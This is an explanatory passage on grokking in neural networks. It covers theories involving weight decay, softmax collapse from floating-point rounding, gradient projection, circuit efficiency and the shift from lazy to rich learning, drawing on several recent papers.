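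*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory in which alignment arises without weight decay. It treats two-hop reasoning as a form of analogy. "Barack's wife" leads to Michelle through an atomic fact, and "Michelle" leads to Michelle through an identity example. Because both lead to Michelle, training gives them similar representations, and what the model learns about one carries over to the other. The paper proves that the cosine similarity between the two representations approaches 1 for analogies of this kind. The proof requires small initial weights, among other conditions, and applies to a transformer reduced to a single simplified block. It shows that small initial weights can be enough for alignment in such a model, but doesn't show that alignment always needs them.

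Regularization can also be too strong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues warn that pushing a model towards rules may weaken its ability to memorize. This matters more for facts than for arithmetic, because no rule can replace the atomic facts. In the standard world at φ = 7.2, each atomic fact appears about once every 610 steps. At the 2024 settings, weight decay shrinks a weight by about 0.6% between two appearances. With 100 times as much weight decay, the weight would shrink by about 46%, and the model might lose facts as fast as it learned them. Networks trained on addition modulo 10 have shown a similar limit, and none grokked at a weight decay of 1.0.

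### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok with no weight decay, which Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their theory. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that many others fail to grok without it because of rounding errors. Their experiments use modular arithmetic and two other standard tasks, not stored facts.

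In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so every training example keeps some influence. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the logit for the correct answer exceeds all the others by about 16, rounding removes the wrong answers from the sum that the loss depends on. The computed loss is then zero, and the example stops pushing the correct logit up. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In 64-bit arithmetic, it requires a gap of about 36.

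Networks with two hidden layers were trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the sums in the training set, collapse began before test accuracy improved at all. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalize but stopped when collapse set in. Calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further.

To prevent collapse, they replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows much more slowly. The networks, trained on 40% of the sums, then grokked without weight decay, even though their parameter norm increased substantially. Grokking therefore does not require a falling norm.

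### Why the logits grow before the network generalizes

Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation for why the logits become so large. Soon after a network had fitted its training data, most of the gradient went into scaling up the existing logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction that scales up the logits reached 0.9.

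They then removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. If θ is the vector of all the weights and g is the gradient, the update uses only

g − (θ·g / θ·θ)·θ

With this change, networks generalized without a long period of memorization first. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps, again without weight decay.

On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling. At first, scaling up the weights lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the weight penalty. Once the two effects balance, further scaling no longer reduces the total loss, and only changes in the direction of the weights can. That would explain why generalization comes late.

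How easily a network can memorize also matters. These networks normally receive each number as a separate symbol, in a vector with 113 positions. When Prieto and colleagues used random binary vectors of length 14 instead, memorization became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay.

### Does this contradict efficiency theory?

These results contradict the idea that explicit weight decay drives all grokking. They are less of a problem for the idea that training favours efficient circuits, because efficiency is the size of the logits relative to the norm. In a network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, doubling every weight doubles the norm and multiplies the logits by eight. If the norm doubles and the logits grow more than eightfold, the network has become more efficient despite its larger norm.

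Removing the scaling direction may even strengthen the preference for efficiency. If the norm can hardly change, the main way to lower the loss is to widen the gaps between logits. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier theory that, in networks of this type, gradient descent increases the margin relative to the norm once the training data are fitted, unless rounding errors stop it. The identity-bridge analysis relies on the same theory. These findings support Varma and colleagues' suggestion that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient solutions.

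The two accounts do differ on what causes the delay. In efficiency theory, the delay occurs because the generalizing circuit develops slowly. But the modified update can produce perfect generalization within 400 steps, so the slowness depends on how training updates the weights and isn't a fixed property of the circuit. Softmax collapse, however, doesn't explain ungrokking, because a network whose gradients have vanished shouldn't lose a general solution when researchers remove training data.

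A third explanation is that grokking is a change from lazy to rich learning. In lazy learning, a network with large initial weights fits its data using the features from its random initialization, and its weights barely change. In rich learning, it develops new features suited to the task. According to Prieto and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues showed that this change can produce grokking without regularization in shallow networks trained with squared error. Squared error penalizes logits that overshoot their target, so scaling them up indefinitely doesn't keep lowering the loss.

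This explanation fits the experiments on initial weights, in which large weights led to memorization and small ones to rules. It is also compatible with efficiency theory, as long as the new features produce larger logits for the same norm. But it attributes the delay to the time a network takes to leave the lazy regime, and a network can do that without first building a separate memorizing circuit. Prieto and colleagues add that large weights make softmax collapse more likely with cross-entropy loss. They found that, without weight decay, collapse stopped learning in an image-recognition task where other researchers had produced grokking by enlarging the initial weights.
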